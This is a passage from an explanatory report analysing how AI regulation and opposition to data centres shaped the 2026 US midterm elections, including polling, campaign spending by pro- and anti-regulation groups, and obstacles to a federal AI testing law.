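Only a third of Republicans criticised the administration in this way, although 61% supported stricter government regulation of AI. At least a quarter of Republicans therefore wanted stricter rules but did not fault the administration's attitude to the risks. These voters agreed with most Democrats about policy but had little reason to punish their own party for its record.

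The survey also casts doubt on the idea that AI became a campaign issue because more people feared a catastrophe. It found that 62% of voters thought AI could get out of control and threaten humanity, roughly the same share as in August 2025. Far more (84%) saw AI as a threat to American workers.

### What did voters mean?

The Cato Institute argues that the economy dominated the election and that AI was a factor but "not a defining issue for many voters". This conclusion suits its opposition to broad AI regulation, but it also cites contrary evidence, including exit polls in which 57% of voters in Texas, 55% in Ohio and 53% in Mississippi called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor.

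In *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) interpret the result as a "warning shot" to politicians who side with the AI industry. They point to Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas, who both beat Republican incumbents after campaigning against data centres. In South Carolina, which Trump won by 18 points in 2024, Republican senator Darline Graham lost despite $4.8 million in support from a group linked to Leading the Future. Republican lobbyist Greta Joynes told them the party's message about beating China on AI "did not resonate at all" where it needed to.

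These races are weak evidence that AI was decisive, because Democrats won almost everywhere and Trump's approval was only 38%. Texas governor Greg Abbott changed his position on data centres and announced a halt to new permits, but still lost to Hinojosa, who said his pause existed "in name only". Voters may have doubted his sincerity or simply wanted a Democrat.

A survey of 1,000 adults in August offers somewhat better evidence of a link. Among people who opposed data centres, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, published in The Conversation, reports that opposition was associated with support for Democrats even after controlling for party, ideology and demographic traits. This still does not show that data centres changed people's votes. Some people may have turned against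 data centres because they disliked Trump, who promoted them.

Primaries are useful evidence because all the candidates belong to the same party. In Utah's Republican primary in June, Stuart Adams, the president of the state senate, lost by 43% to 34% after championing a huge AI data centre. That month Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, lost a Democratic primary for Congress in Manhattan, although a pro-regulation group spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent only $8 million opposing him. Two races are too few to settle the question, and each had local causes, but they fit the view that a nearby data centre can sway votes more easily than a law about testing models.

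Votes against data centres are weak evidence of support for AI testing. Voters approved 40 of the 41 local measures to restrict data centres or related construction, just over half of which were in Ohio. When the August survey asked people to explain their opposition, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of utilities. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or its industry. One of these respondents wanted AI "proven safe" before wide use, but a developer could satisfy most of the other complaints by building elsewhere or paying for its own power.

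Alex Roark, a former federal communications official who now runs a technology policy group, told Broadband Breakfast that voters were objecting to the concentration of power. People with that concern might welcome independent audits, but they might equally prefer higher taxes on technology companies or limits on their size.

Candidates who campaigned on AI safety had some success. Manny Rutinel made his work on Colorado's AI law central to his campaign and won the state's 8th congressional district, one of the ten toss-up districts that the AI Policy Institute had polled. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, also won a House seat. Both were Democrats in a very good year for Democrats, so nobody can say how many votes they won because of their positions on AI.

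### Why has broad support produced so little federal law?

A US testing law has to pass the House, get 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and avoid a presidential veto, so its opponents can stop it at any of these steps. Until January 2027, they also benefit from Republican control of Congress and a president who prefers voluntary measures.

Blocking a bill is less risky for legislators when voters pay little attention to the issue. Most voters would probably approve if their representative voted for mandatory tests, but few would notice if the bill died in committee. Companies that expect to bear the cost will notice, and they can follow every amendment.

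Some of those companies' investors and executives also paid for campaigns. Leading the Future received $125 million from donors such as Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). The group advocates a federal framework in place of state rules. Gold (2025), in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, reported that one of its advertisements for a Texas Republican praised investment in American technology and the race to beat China without mentioning AI directly.

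But Public First, which supports regulation, spent even more, putting over $63 million into the midterms compared with at least $54 million from Leading the Future, according to NDTV Profit. Much of its money also came from the industry, since Anthropic supplied half of the $80 million raised by Public First's affiliate, Public First Action. Ten of the 17 congressional candidates that Public First backed won, compared with 41 of 48 for Leading the Future. The difference is weak evidence of voters' views, because Leading the Future chose more candidates in safe seats.

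Campaign money can still help to explain the lack of a law, because a group can influence Congress without winning elections. The attack on Bores may have warned other politicians that they could be attacked for supporting strict AI rules, and donations may buy access to lawmakers who can weaken a bill. Neither effect would show up in election results. The attack also cost Leading the Future a planned $25 million donation, which Brockman dropped after the race because OpenAI's employees protested.

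Neither network can rely on the politicians it supports. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the main beneficiaries of Leading the Future's spending, called for federal guardrails after winning. Byron Donalds, the Republican governor-elect of Florida, supported state AI regulations that the network's funders opposed.

Disagreement over the content of a law is another obstacle. A proposal that combines audits with a freeze on state laws, as the Great American AI Act did, can lose the support of people who would back audits alone. Lawmakers can also respond to the public's general wish for regulation without regulating frontier models. For example, the Senate had scheduled a vote for 9 November, six days after the election, on whether to open debate on a bill that would make data centres pay for the grid upgrades they need. A senator who voted to open debate could tell constituents that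 Congress was acting on AI.

The new Congress may be more willing to regulate AI. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members to fear voters on this issue more than they fear the industry's money. If enough members believe the election was a verdict on AI, they may pass new rules even though few voters had testing in mind. The Cato Institute expects the White House to resist broad regulation and thinks agreement is more likely on narrower subjects, such as privacy, chatbots and children's safety online. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so a law requiring tests before release would need either the president's consent or the votes of many Republicans.
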